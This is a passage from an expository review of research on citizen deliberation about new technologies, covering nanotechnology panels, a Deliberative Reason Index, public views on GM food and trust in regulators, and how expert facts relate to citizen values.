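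Panelists also became more certain about the facts but less certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks. Hamlett and colleagues report that 82% were at least somewhat certain of this before the forum and 66% afterwards. Over the same month, the share who thought most scientists were confident about the benefits rose slightly, from 92% to 96%, so the panelists had not simply adopted what they took to be the scientists' view. Something in the forum seems to have given them doubts, but these figures can't show whether it was a fact, an argument or another panelist.

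### Opinions without a briefing

People can hold steady opinions about a technology while knowing very little about it. *Nanotechnology as an experiment in democracy* (Priest and Greenhalgh, 2011) followed 76 residents of South Carolina from summer 2007 to autumn 2009. This was a survey panel, in which the same people answered questions repeatedly. They did not meet to deliberate, and their only briefing was a neutral definition of nanotechnology.

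The researchers recruited the participants through organisations, including a Kiwanis club, a chamber of commerce, three churches, the environmental group Sierra Club and a day care centre. In long opening interviews, about two-thirds thought well of nanotechnology, although not all of them could say exactly what it meant. They reasoned from their experience with other technologies, from general expectations about technology and sometimes from news or fiction.

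Participants then rated nanotechnology's benefits, its risks and the need to regulate it on 22 five-point scales, and did so again in three later surveys. Among the 34 who completed all four surveys, none of the ratings changed significantly. The largest change was in the perceived benefit for agriculture and food, which rose from 3.53 to 4.03, but with so few people this could easily be chance.

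Priest and Greenhalgh conclude that ordinary people can form reasonable and stable opinions about a complex technology. The stability would make sense if these opinions come from general attitudes to technology, which don't depend on knowing many facts. But participants also reported getting little new information from the media during those years, so they had little reason to reconsider. Because the study had no knowledge test, its results cannot show which participants learned but kept their opinions and which learned nothing.

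Priest and Greenhalgh suggest that the opening interview could have fixed people's views by asking them to explain those views aloud. The people who stayed to the end also tended to be better educated and richer than those who left, and were probably more interested in technology.

The study is still useful for interpreting the NCTF, which took place during the same period. Opinions in South Carolina barely changed without a briefing, and national polls found public awareness of nanotechnology almost unchanged between 2006 and 2009. These findings make it less likely that events in the news changed NCTF panelists' minds, but they are a weak substitute for a control group because the participants and questions were different.

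In one of those polls, conducted in 2008, Hart Research Associates asked a national sample about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology, gave them a much shorter briefing than the NCTF panelists received, and asked again. The table compares the results, as Priest and Greenhalgh report them, with the NCTF panelists' answers about nanotechnology for human enhancement.

| View | National poll, before information | National poll, after | NCTF, before | NCTF, after |
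|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 48% | 9% | 55% | 3% |
| Risks greater | 6% | 23% | 6% | 28% |
| About equal | 25% | 38% | 16% | 23% |
| Benefits greater | 20% | 30% | 23% | 46% |

A few minutes of information gave most poll respondents an opinion. Cobb treats the similar change in the NCTF as evidence that deliberation helps people understand their own interests, but the poll respondents formed opinions without any deliberation. NCTF panelists were more likely than poll respondents to pick a side and less likely to answer "about equal". They may have differed because they studied for a month, or because they were asked about enhancement instead of nanotechnology in general.

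### Measuring whether opinions follow from reasons

Political scientists have since developed a measure that doesn't rely on a quiz. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) uses a Deliberative Reason Index to compare the policies people want (their preferences) with the beliefs and values behind them (their considerations). In a group that reasons well, any two members should agree on policy roughly as much as they agree on considerations.

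Before and after the deliberation, participants privately sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", then rank a set of policy options, usually fewer than ten.

The researchers take every possible pair of participants and calculate two correlations. One, C, measures how similarly the pair sorted the statements, and the other, P, how similarly they ranked the options. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1. If each pair is a point on a graph, with C on one axis and P on the other, then the pairs with perfect consistency lie on the diagonal line where C equals P. The distance of any other pair from that line is

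distance = |C − P| / √2

A participant's score depends on the distances for all the pairs that include her, and the group's index combines its members' scores. Short distances give a high index. Answers that look random give an index near 0, and most groups have an index between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, Anna, Beth and Carl consider a genetically modified potato and rank five policies, from a ban to unrestricted sale. Anna and Beth sort the statements in much the same way, since both care about cheap food and trust the regulator. Carl does neither. But Beth's policy ranking is close to Carl's, because the party she votes for wants a ban. During the discussion she realises that few of her own reasons support a ban, so she changes her ranking, while Anna and Carl change nothing.

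| Pair | Considerations (C) | Preferences before (P) | Distance before | Preferences after (P) | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Beth | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Anna and Carl | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.07 | −0.6 | 0.07 |
| Beth and Carl | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | −0.6 | 0.14 |

The average distance falls from 0.59 to 0.09, so the group's index rises steeply. But the three agree no more than before about what to do with the potato, since the average correlation between their preferences goes from −0.10 to −0.13. Beth has switched sides. Anna and Carl were consistent all along, because they disagree about the policy roughly as much as about the reasons.

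Cobb's comparison could fail when information moves people with different values in opposite directions. The index suits this case because it can rise without everyone moving the same way.

A situation like Beth's appears to have been common in a citizens' jury on the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The 12 jurors began with fairly similar views about the forest and the road but disagreed about what should be done. Their index was −0.07 at the start and rose to 0.49 by the end. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute the low initial index to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests, which had divided people who agreed on much of the substance.

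### Results on technology panels

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in 16. Several of the forums dealt with new or technical subjects: biobanks (stores of tissue samples and health data for research), energy, and genome editing in humans or other organisms.

| Group | People analysed | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biobank, University of British Columbia | 19 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
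| Biobank, Mayo Clinic | 18 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Biobank, Western Australia, lay citizens | 10 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Biobank, Western Australia, stakeholders | 16 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Energy, Western Australia | 22 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Energy, New South Wales | 14 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Energy, Victoria | 16 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Genome editing, Australian citizens' jury | 17 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Genome editing, control group | 19 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

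The rises in the three energy panels, the lay biobank panel in Western Australia and the genome-editing jury were significant at the 5% level. The other two lay biobank panels improved less, and their gains could be due to chance. Lay citizens did better than stakeholders in Western Australia, but one group had 10 people and the other 16, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The genome-editing jury is the most informative case, because a control group completed the same survey at the same two times without deliberating. The jury's score rose by 0.13 and the control group's by 0.02. But the jury had started lower, and the two groups finished almost level, at 0.47 and 0.45. Some of the jury's improvement may therefore have occurred without deliberation, because an unusually low first score tends to be followed by a more typical one.

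The index can also change without deliberation. In another forum, in the Swedish city of Uppsala, the control group's index fell from 0.40 to 0.28, a change about as large as the genome-editing jury's gain. The index rose by 0.19 and 0.24 in the two Uppsala groups that did deliberate, and these larger changes are harder to attribute to ordinary variation. Across all the forums, Niemeyer and colleagues estimate that taking part raised the index by about 0.11 to 0.12.

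They also looked for features that made a difference. Participants' education, age and gender had no detectable effect, which counts against the worry that only graduates can handle such tasks. Group building, meaning activities at the start that prepare participants to work together, mattered most. Forums ranged from those that began with information and hardly any introductions to those in which participants worked out their own rules for discussion. Each step up a five-level scale of group building was associated with an index about 0.08 higher. Group building helped most on complex issues, and the biobank, energy and genome-editing forums all scored 3 on a complexity scale of 1 to 4.

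*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (Veri and Niemeyer, 2025) added three Swiss forums and compared combinations of features across all 22. Reasoning improved most where group building came with longer deliberation and little or no voting. Voting, stakeholders with strategic interests and a large influence on the final decision were associated with smaller gains, no change or decline. Veri and Niemeyer suspect that participants who expect a vote concentrate on winning it. Members of a citizens' jury that ends in a vote might therefore learn less from their discussion than members of a consensus conference on the same subject, but none of the forums tested this directly. Voting and group building were also closely related, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects.

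### What the index leaves out

A panel can score high on the index and still have its facts wrong. Participants sort factual claims as well as statements of value. One claim in the Queensland survey was that erosion from the road was permanently damaging the coral reefs, and whether this was true has no effect on the index. If every member of a panel wrongly believed that a modified crop could not breed with its wild relatives, and their preferences followed from that belief, the panel would get an excellent score. This limitation exists because Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately designed the index to avoid any outside judgment about the right answer.

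The index also doesn't show whether people changed their preferences to fit their reasons or their reasons to fit their preferences. Beth could have kept her support for a ban and come to share Carl's distrust of the regulator to justify it. The distances would have shrunk just as much, although most people would call this rationalising. Researchers can check which changed by comparing the answers about preferences and the answers about reasons separately.

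Another objection is that panelists might be conforming or repeating an expert's view. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that if people copied each other's preferences but not their reasons, pairs would move away from the line and the index would fall. They concede that the index would rise if people copied both, but note that pairs who still disagreed on both also moved closer to the line. They think experts' framing is unlikely to explain the gains because forums present several perspectives. That argument is weaker where the briefing or witness list was one-sided. They also acknowledge that information alone can raise the index somewhat, and that its effect is hard to separate from that of discussion.

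The index also depends on technical choices. Researchers write a new set of statements for each issue, so an index of 0.5 on biobanks and one of 0.5 on energy are not strictly comparable. *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), the manual for a software package that computes the index, offers an original and an adjusted formula. The package also tests whether a group's result could be due to chance by comparing it with the results of thousands of random rearrangements of the data. This is a useful precaution for small panels, where one person with unusual answers affects a large share of the data. In a panel of twelve, that person affects 11 of the 66 pairs.

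Veri is an author of all three works, so the index still needs testing by researchers who had no part in developing it. They could measure one panel with both the index and a quiz on facts that matter to the decision, and give a second group the briefing to read without discussion. If the panelists who learned those facts were also the ones whose preferences moved closer to their reasons, that would be much better evidence that learning drives judgment than a quiz or an index alone.

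## From "is it safe?" to "who controls it and who benefits?"

Cobb suspected his quiz had tested facts that gave nobody a reason to support or oppose human enhancement. Research on genetically modified (GM) food suggests that lay people instead rely mostly on what they know about the companies that sell a technology and the authorities that regulate it. They may begin by asking whether it is safe, but they soon ask who wanted it, who will profit and who will be responsible if it goes wrong.

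Suppose a panel is considering a maize plant that makes its own insecticide. A panelist asks whether a plant that poisons insects could also poison people. An expert replies that tests have found no evidence of harm, but agrees that they were short and that nobody can rule out an effect after decades. More questions about toxicology will not settle that, so the panelist asks something she can judge for herself, whether anyone needs the maize enough to justify an unknown risk. If most of the gain goes to the seed company, she wants to know why shoppers should bear the risk. She then asks whether the company and the regulator would look for harm once the maize was on sale, and whether they would admit to finding it, which she judges by how they behaved last time. Finally, she asks whether she can refuse to eat the maize, which depends on whether shops label it.

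Something like the start of this sequence may have happened at the 1987 Danish conference, where unanswered questions reportedly left participants with doubts. The later steps are better documented, mainly in research on GM food from the end of the 1990s.

### What people in five countries asked about GM food

*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) describes the PABE project, which the European Commission funded. Between September 1998 and October 1999, researchers in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain recruited 432 people for 55 focus groups. Each group had 6 to 11 people and met for two hours with a researcher moderating. Some groups met twice, bringing the total to about 140 hours of discussion. The researchers wanted variety, so they recruited separate groups of churchgoers, parents of young children, unemployed people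 on low incomes, rural residents and people with a scientific education. They excluded farmers and anyone who worked in biotechnology.

Unlike lay panels, these groups gave no verdict, questioned no experts and received very little information, because the researchers wanted to find out what people already thought was relevant. Each moderator began with about half an hour on changes in food and farming, without mentioning GM crops. Participants then heard a dictionary definition and some examples, such as pest-resistant maize. In the last half hour they heard three stock arguments, from a regulator, a biotechnology company and an environmental organisation.

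Twelve questions kept coming up in all five countries. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | What participants asked |
|---|---|
| Need and benefit | Why do we need GM products, and who will benefit? |
| The decision | Who decided to develop them, and how? |
| Information and choice | Why did nobody tell us before they reached the shops? Why can't we choose whether to buy them? |
| Control | Are regulators strong enough to stand up to large companies? Can they enforce their rules? |
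| Risk | Has anyone seriously assessed the risks, including the long-term ones? Who did it, and how? How did they allow for what nobody can know? |
| Mistakes | What is the plan if unforeseen harm occurs, and who will answer for it? |

Only the questions about risk concern the hazard itself, and even these ask who did the assessment.

Participants knew little about genetics and admitted it. Many were unsure how genetic modification differed from ordinary breeding. But few of their worries rested on false beliefs about genes. They reasoned from everyday knowledge of plants and animals, such as that bees fly from field to field and that pests have often become resistant to pesticides. They also knew from their own workplaces that people don't fully follow safety rules. Most of all, they talked about how institutions had handled earlier risks.

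The example participants used most was BSE, or mad cow disease. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that the disease had probably spread to people. Participants also mentioned asbestos, dioxins in animal feed and, in France, water pollution from pig farms in Brittany. Many of the officials and company staff whom Marris and colleagues interviewed saw BSE as the event that had destroyed public trust, but the focus groups saw it as typical. They had concluded from BSE and similar cases that authorities call things safe when they cannot know, act only after journalists or campaigners expose a problem, and write rules that people break through incompetence, fraud or lack of money.

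The groups took it for granted that any new technology would have unforeseen effects, and they did not demand a guarantee of safety. They objected when officials denied that such effects would occur. Group after group criticised the regulator's stock phrase that there was no scientific evidence of harm, because a lack of evidence does not show that there is no harm. Since they expected surprises, they wanted a good reason for taking the chance. One participant said that if tomatoes were about to die out and only genetic modification could save them, people would agree to try it. Marris and colleagues conclude that participants were weighing uncertainty against need more than risks against benefits. That judgment combines a factual estimate with a view about what is worth having.

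### Why the answers differed for medicine

Participants were more favourable to GM medicines than to GM food, which suggests that they did not simply distrust everyone in charge. Personal benefit was only part of the reason. A medicine goes to patients who need it, usually for a limited time, while everyone eats several times a day. A doctor explains the drug, the leaflet lists side effects, and the patient can stop taking it. Participants also believed that medicines went through stricter tests and that doctors reported problems afterwards, so that someone would notice a mistake.

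They made distinctions within each field too. They thought pest resistance was a better reason to modify a crop than slower ripening or a change in taste. Modified microbes in a sealed factory worried them less than modified animals. They doubted that anyone could keep drug-producing crops out of human food indefinitely, whatever the rules required.

This picture of medicine was idealised, as Marris and colleagues acknowledge. Patients take some drugs for life. Health professionals gave French patients blood contaminated with HIV. They also gave children growth hormone taken from human corpses, which infected some of the children with a fatal brain disease. The groups had little time to discuss such cases, so nobody knows how much these would have changed participants' minds. The comparison shows that people were judging particular arrangements for testing, information and choice, but not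 that they understood those arrangements accurately.

### How far the method produced the result

The researchers expected national differences but found much the same arguments everywhere, even though the GM controversy was intense in Britain and France and barely existed in Spain. The groups with a scientific education didn't stand out either, which is hard to explain if concern comes from ignorance of science.

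But the design may have encouraged participants to talk about institutions. An opening half hour on food and farming, two or three years after the BSE announcement, was likely to bring BSE to mind. The moderators used the three stock arguments mainly to find out what people thought of the organisations behind them. Before the first group met, the team had also listed untrustworthy behaviour in related fields as a possible influence, and it drew on an earlier British study from its own research centre that had similar findings. Marris and colleagues considered whether using the same methods had made the countries look alike. They rejected this, partly because participants could raise whatever they liked, but acknowledged that only comparison with other teams' research could fully settle it.

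The focus groups also skipped the step in which an expert admits to uncertainty, because participants assumed it from the start. Exercises that include experts help show whether people ask the same questions after meeting scientists.

### The same concerns across 17 British dialogues

Chilvers and Macnaghten (2011), in *The Future of Science Governance*, reviewed 17 public dialogues that Sciencewise, a British government-funded centre, had sponsored since 2005. The subjects included nanotechnology, synthetic biology, stem cells, geoengineering and the police use of DNA, and more familiar matters such as household energy. In a journal article also titled *The future of science governance*, Macnaghten and Chilvers (2014) identify five recurring concerns in what appear to be the same 17 dialogues: the purposes of the science, trust, inclusion, the speed and direction of innovation, and equity.

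Safety is not one of the five, although it came up in many of the dialogues. The report on one series, the Nanodialogues, says, "Safety was a sideshow. The real concern was with where companies are taking us".

Participants in the synthetic biology dialogue wanted to ask researchers why they were doing the work, what they would gain from it and how they knew they were right. They worried that pressure to publish led scientists to concentrate on good outcomes and miss the risks. One woman said she felt powerless to stop a whole team of scientists. Participants in the Nanodialogues expected the benefits of nanotechnology to go to the rich and powerful, and those in the stem cell dialogue feared that medical research would favour the illnesses of wealthy countries.

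Trust varied by field, as it had in the focus groups. In six dialogues, including those on synthetic biology, industrial biotechnology and geoengineering, people rarely trusted the government to act in the public interest, while in three dialogues on medical research they generally did. Chilvers and Macnaghten report that distrust was greatest where government seemed close to industry. Distrust was clear in the industrial biotechnology dialogue even though the organisers had set out to build confidence. Participants were mostly enthusiastic about science, and trusted scientists' motives more than those of ministers or companies.

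This is better evidence about informed groups than PABE provides, since the dialogues supplied information and expert opinion. It is still indirect, because the organisers wrote the reports, the reviewers chose the themes, and nobody counted how many participants held each view. Macnaghten and Wynne have also written together, so the two projects come from the same school of research and might notice similar things. Chilvers and Macnaghten complain that the dialogue reports contain little analysis of why people distrusted the government, which makes it hard to tell whether that distrust was a reasoned judgment or a general mood.

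For the 2014 article, Macnaghten and Chilvers also interviewed 40 senior people in British science policy and found that institutions had responded only partially to the five concerns. The earlier review suggests that institutions had done something about inclusion but much less about the purposes of research or the speed of innovation. A regulator can add a lay member to a committee much more easily than it can answer a panel that asks why the research is happening at all.

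### Confidence in government and business at the NCTF

The NCTF questionnaires covered a narrower point, asking panelists how much confidence they had in the federal government and in business to protect the public from significant risks of nanotechnology. Cobb reports the answers of 85 people before the forum and 68 afterwards.

| Confidence | Government, before | Government, after | Business, before | Business, after |
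|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or a fair amount | 21% | 28% | 13% | 13% |
| Some | 31% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Very little | 26% | 32% | 44% | 59% |
| Not sure | 22% | 2% | 15% | 0% |

After a month of study, about one panelist in four had substantial confidence in the government and about one in eight had it in business, a statistically significant gap. Confidence in the government had risen from 21% of 85 people to 28% of 68, but that rise is not statistically significant and amounts to a change from about 18 people to about 19.

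The main change after the forum was that almost every panelist had an opinion. Among those who gave one, the share with very little confidence in the government was 33% both before and after, so the forum did not make panelists noticeably more suspicious of it. The share with very little confidence in business rose from 52% to 59%. The business figure needs some caution, because a panelist may think that protecting the public is the government's job and that companies will do only what the law requires.

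Most panelists also doubted that the benefits would be widely shared. Before the forum, 73% thought that enhancements would be too expensive for the average American or available only to the wealthiest, and 81% thought so afterwards. The share who wanted the government to guarantee access rose from 57% to 64%, though neither change is statistically significant. Many panelists evidently wanted the government to do more even though confidence in it was low. Someone who doubts that an agency has the staff or independence to do its job may conclude that it needs more of both.

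These questionnaires show that after the briefing and the sessions with experts, most panelists were still unconvinced that the people in charge would protect them. They can't show that panelists' concern moved from safety to control during the discussions, because the researchers chose the questions.

### Can a record of conduct stand in for evidence of safety?

The obvious objection is that these panelists are no longer answering the question of safety. Whether a protein causes allergies depends on the protein, not on who developed it, so a panel that rejects a crop because ministers misled people about beef has let general distrust decide a technical matter. British politicians made a version of this complaint in the 1990s, when they asked for decisions based on "sound science" and often described the public as ignorant or hysterical.

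The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999), a briefing by British social scientists that draws prominently on Wynne's work, argues that people who cannot assess a risk have good reason to assess those who create or regulate it. Shoppers could not test GM soya, but they could notice that the supermarket chain Tesco first said it was unable to label products containing GM ingredients, and that the food industry soon afterwards announced it would label them. The briefing defends one side of the dispute, and a critic could fairly answer that Tesco's change of mind is evidence about its candour, not about the soya.

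Both sides have a point, and arithmetic shows where each applies. Suppose that one new food in ten has a serious flaw, and that a careful regulator approves 95% of the sound foods and only 20% of the flawed ones. Its approval lowers the chance that a food is flawed from 10% to about 2%. Another regulator approves everything, so its approval leaves the chance at 10%. A panelist who cannot test the food herself therefore needs to know which regulator she is dealing with, and she would judge that from its past conduct. But the careless regulator's approval does not make the food more dangerous, so distrusting a regulator is a reason to ignore its assurance, not to conclude that the food is unsafe.

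Past conduct proved a good guide in one case from the United States. In 1998 regulators there approved StarLink, a GM maize, for animal feed only, because they could not rule out that one of its proteins would cause allergies in people. The approval depended on farmers, mills and grain stores keeping it apart from maize for human food. BSE had already given people reason to doubt that such separation would work. Britain had banned cattle feed made from the remains of cattle and sheep in 1988, but feed mills went on contaminating one product with another, and tens of thousands of cattle born after the ban caught the disease. In September 2000 tests found StarLink in taco shells. The European focus groups had predicted this kind of failure a year or two earlier, when they doubted that rules could keep a drug-producing crop out of food.

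They would have been right about the rules, but not necessarily about the harm. American health officials tested people who had reported allergic reactions to StarLink and found no evidence that the protein was responsible. The record of mills and inspectors helps predict how they will act, but not what a protein does in the body.

The British scare over the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, shows that judging officials by their past conduct can mislead people. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Health officials replied that the vaccine was safe, but some parents recalled that officials had said the same about beef during the BSE crisis. MMR coverage among two-year-olds in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and measles outbreaks followed.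 Press coverage of the paper also contributed, so BSE explains only part of the fall. But parents who reasoned from BSE reached the wrong answer. In 2002 Danish researchers who had studied more than 500,000 children reported that autism was no more common among those who had received the vaccine than among the others. *The Lancet* retracted the original paper in 2010.

The cases differ mainly in that people could check the claim about MMR without trusting the British government. Other countries used the vaccine, and researchers independent of that government could compare children who had received it with children who had not. Once such evidence exists, it hardly matters whether the person giving the assurance is trustworthy. No comparable test could have shown in 1998 that thousands of farms and grain stores would keep StarLink separate for years.

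Refusal also had very different consequences. A European who avoided GM soya gave up almost nothing, so even a slight doubt could justify avoiding it. Parents who refused MMR exposed their own children and other people's to measles. The focus groups' question about need covers this difference well, as long as people also ask what would happen if they refused.

The critics are therefore right when independent evidence about the outcome exists, or when the bad record comes from a different kind of task. The defenders are right when the outcome depends on what people will do for years to come, such as whether they will inspect a product, report problems and withdraw it. Most technologies put to lay panels raise both kinds of question, so a panel that asks only about institutions can miss available evidence about the outcome.

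Panelists who judge institutions from memory also have a biased sample. People remember BSE, but few could name a product that a regulator refused to approve. A good reputation can mislead too, as it did the French patients who trusted their doctors about blood. Along with the science, organisers could give panelists the regulator's record, including how often it inspects, what it has rejected and how long it took to act on earlier warnings. Someone would have to choose which cases to include, and it should probably not be the regulator.

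## Who judges what: expert facts and citizen values

A new maize raises questions of fact, such as whether it is safe, and of value, such as whether anybody needs it. One common approach has experts say what will happen and citizens say whether they want it. *Discriminating Citizens*, by the Cardiff University social scientists Evans and Plows, quotes a version of this from Lord May. As president of the Royal Society in 2001, he said that values, beliefs and feelings govern society's choice of a future, and that science has no special place in debates about values but supplies the facts and uncertainties. The Danish rule that experts may correct a panel's facts but not its attitudes assumes the same division.

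Leaving facts to experts and values to citizens works well enough in simple cases. An entomologist can count the bees that a crop kills, and a panel can decide whether cheaper maize is worth losing them. But people without scientific training sometimes know facts that the experts don't, and experts make value judgments when they estimate risks. Citizens also can't choose sensibly between outcomes until somebody tells them which ones are possible.

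### The case for dividing the work

The best defence of the division comes from the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2012), in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*. He points out that making policy is a full-time job, and that even conscientious voters, most of whom have other work, don't have time to master economics and toxicology. He would therefore ask citizens only to choose society's basic aims, including what people value for its own sake, the limits on what the state may do to achieve it, and how much of one aim to give up for another. Politicians, officials and experts would then work out the means, though in principle an AI system could also do this.

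For instance, citizens might decide that the country should use less insecticide, even if maize costs them slightly more, and that no farmer may contaminate a neighbour's organic crop. Specialists would then work out whether modified maize, crop rotation or an insecticide tax would best meet these goals.

Christiano gives two main reasons for leaving aims to citizens. First, people come to understand their own values and interests through ordinary life, without special training. Second, a person's choice of aims reflects their interests and background much more than their choice of a scientific theory does, so people have a stronger claim to a vote on aims than on theories.

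The specialists might pursue their own aims or ignore the best science, and Christiano relies on four safeguards against this. Some specialists share the citizens' aims. Chains of people with overlapping knowledge pass expert findings along, as when an economist explains a model to a policy analyst, who explains it to a journalist. Rival parties have a reason to expose each other's errors, and people who get things wrong can lose their reputation or their office. If these safeguards work, a minister doesn't need to understand a theory fully, as long as it has substantial support among the relevant experts. Christiano admits that this is "a very big if" and claims only that such a system is possible.

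He is writing about whole democracies and mentions citizens' juries only in a footnote, as places where a "mini" version of the division operates. His safeguards are weaker for a panel that meets for a few weekends, because it has no party researchers to warn it about a bad argument and cannot vote anyone out. In national politics, rival parties look for each other's mistakes without being asked, but a panel hears rival experts only if the organisers invite them.

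### What the sheep farmers knew

The best-known challenge to the division comes from Cumbria, in northern England, where Brian Wynne, who later worked on the PABE focus groups, interviewed hill farmers about the scientific advice they received after the Chernobyl accident. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) describes how thunderstorms in May 1986 washed radioactive caesium onto the hills. Scientists first said that this would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, supposedly for three weeks, and then extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions initially covered about 9,000 British farms, and the last ones ended only in June 2012 (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*).

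The scientists had expected the contamination to fall quickly because they relied on studies of lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. Caesium stays available to roots in the acid, peaty soil of the uplands, so the lambs kept eating it with the grass.

Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known about this mistake and had warned the government. The farmers had not discovered it, but they knew about sheep and grazing. When officials advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, the farmers knew the valley had far too little grass. They also spotted a flaw in an experiment. Scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots and compared the sheep there with sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the results. The scientists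 ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

The farmers were right about how penned sheep would behave, which is a factual question. An organiser who had asked only about their values would not have heard their answer.

The farmers had weaker evidence when they suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant of causing the contamination. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from there. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. The farmers were therefore partly right, but their suspicion rested largely on the secrecy about the fire and on a map that showed the restricted area close to the plant, neither of which could identify the source of the caesium.

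### Value choices inside a risk estimate

The sheep restrictions also show how a technical number can contain a value choice. The government's limit was 1,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram of meat. Nisbet points out that this in effect treated a lamb just above the limit as unsafe and one just below it as safe. In a later review, the Food Standards Agency estimated the radiation dose people would actually receive from eating the lamb. Even for the more highly exposed consumers, it was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the usual reference level of 1. The restrictions ended after that review and a public consultation.

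Instruments can measure the becquerels in meat, but people have to judge how small a dose is worth preventing and how much income farmers should lose to prevent it. The limit on radioactivity in meat had settled both questions for decades, although it looked like a purely scientific figure.

Researchers also have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept or reject a claim. When the evidence is incomplete, either choice may be wrong, and the evidence alone can't show which mistake would be worse. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. To keep the division between expert facts and citizen values, scientists could report probabilities and let citizens set the threshold. This would help with the final decision, but by then researchers have already chosen which harms to measure, and they can't calculate the probability of a harm without data on it.

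### Choosing aims without knowing the options

In Christiano's account, citizens choose trade-offs between aims, and experts discuss which trade-offs are necessary. One of his examples is whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment, and by how much. Citizens need to know this before they can say what they want, because they face a hard choice if many jobs would be lost but have nothing to trade off if none would.

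Panelists who are told that the alternative to modified maize is more spraying may accept the maize. If they also hear that crop rotation would control the pest, they may refuse it, even though their values haven't changed. The expert who lists the options therefore strongly influences a decision that supposedly belongs to citizens. Ivanković's *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* examines Christiano's account in light of a related problem, which is that how someone arranges options affects what people choose.

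The practical remedy is for panelists to state their aims provisionally, hear from experts what each aim would require giving up and what else might achieve it, and then revise their aims. Christiano describes a deliberation that citizens start and experts complete, but he also wants citizens to influence research and to point out where their experience contradicts a theory. A consensus conference leaves some room for this exchange, because panelists can question the experts again on the second day.

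### Experts without certificates

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, accept that the scientists should have listened to the sheep farmers, but deny that this is an argument for consulting the public on technical questions. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction, since a lay person is not an expert. They call the farmers "experience-based experts", who had specialist knowledge but no certificate for it. Such experts belong to small groups, and a shopper in London knew no more than the ministry about how hill sheep behave. On this view, scientists also have no special authority outside their own specialism.

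Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to add to a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it intelligently with specialists. The farmers had contributory expertise. To use it, the scientists needed enough interactional expertise to understand the farmers, but they seemed reluctant to acquire that expertise. In such cases Collins and Evans suggest a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself.

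Collins and Evans then separate two kinds of right to take part. People have a say on technical questions because of relevant knowledge, and on political questions because they are citizens or have something at stake. This keeps much of the simple division, with the farmers now counted as experts. But someone still has to decide whose experience is relevant. Collins and Evans exclude astrologers, for example, and admit that they can justify this with little more than an appeal to the practices of Western science. A beekeeper's claim to know about a crop's effects on insects would be much harder to judge. On panels the organisers usually decide whose experience is relevant, and the social scientist Les Levidow has criticised how they enforce the line between experts and citizens.

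### The value of not being involved

Evans and Plows apply the same distinction to citizens. They count campaigners who have taught themselves genetics as experts who, like scientists, have commitments that come with their expertise. They would leave judgments about what society should do to people outside both groups, whose "very non-engagement" is their "chief virtue". They would recruit open-minded people with no strong views on the subject, then let them hear experts who disagree. Jurors can judge which claims deserve belief without becoming geneticists, if they learn enough about who is making each claim, how that person reached it and what critics say.

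Their example is *GM Nation?*, a British public debate about GM crops in 2003. About 16,000 people came to some 670 public meetings, and most of them were already involved in the argument. The organisers also recruited 77 people to match set demographic criteria and put them in ten discussion groups. Evans and Plows argue that the 77 represented the public better. The group's views were close to those in larger, more representative surveys. Its members became more cautious about GM crops as they learned more, but stayed less hostile than the people at the open meetings.

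Choosing people who are not already engaged has drawbacks too. People with no opinion may depend more on the briefing, so a slanted one could do more damage. They are not necessarily neutral, since someone who has never thought about farming still benefits from cheap food. Excluding everyone already involved may also exclude the people with the most to lose. Evans and Plows address part of this by giving engaged people a separate forum, where experts of every kind, including campaigners, test one another's factual claims. They acknowledge the paradox that citizens become less ordinary the more they take part in a debate about science.

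### A crop with no observed harm after three years

Suppose a panel is asked, "Should a crop be released if a field trial finds no harm in three years?" The crop is a maize that makes its own insecticide. Researchers took 20 pairs of fields, planted this maize in one field of each pair and conventional maize in the other, and counted butterflies. They found no statistically significant decline.

Under the simple division, experts report that result and citizens decide whether they want the maize. But the result depends on how the researchers designed the trial. Suppose the maize really reduces butterfly numbers by 10%, and the natural difference between paired fields has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The researchers report harm only if a harmless crop would produce a decline as large as the one they measured less than 5% of the time. The table compares this design with two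 alternatives.

| Pairs of fields | Threshold for reporting harm | Chance of detecting the 10% decline | Chance of a false alarm about a harmless crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 42% | 5% |
| 20 | 20% | 74% | 20% |
| 100 | 5% | 95% | 5% |

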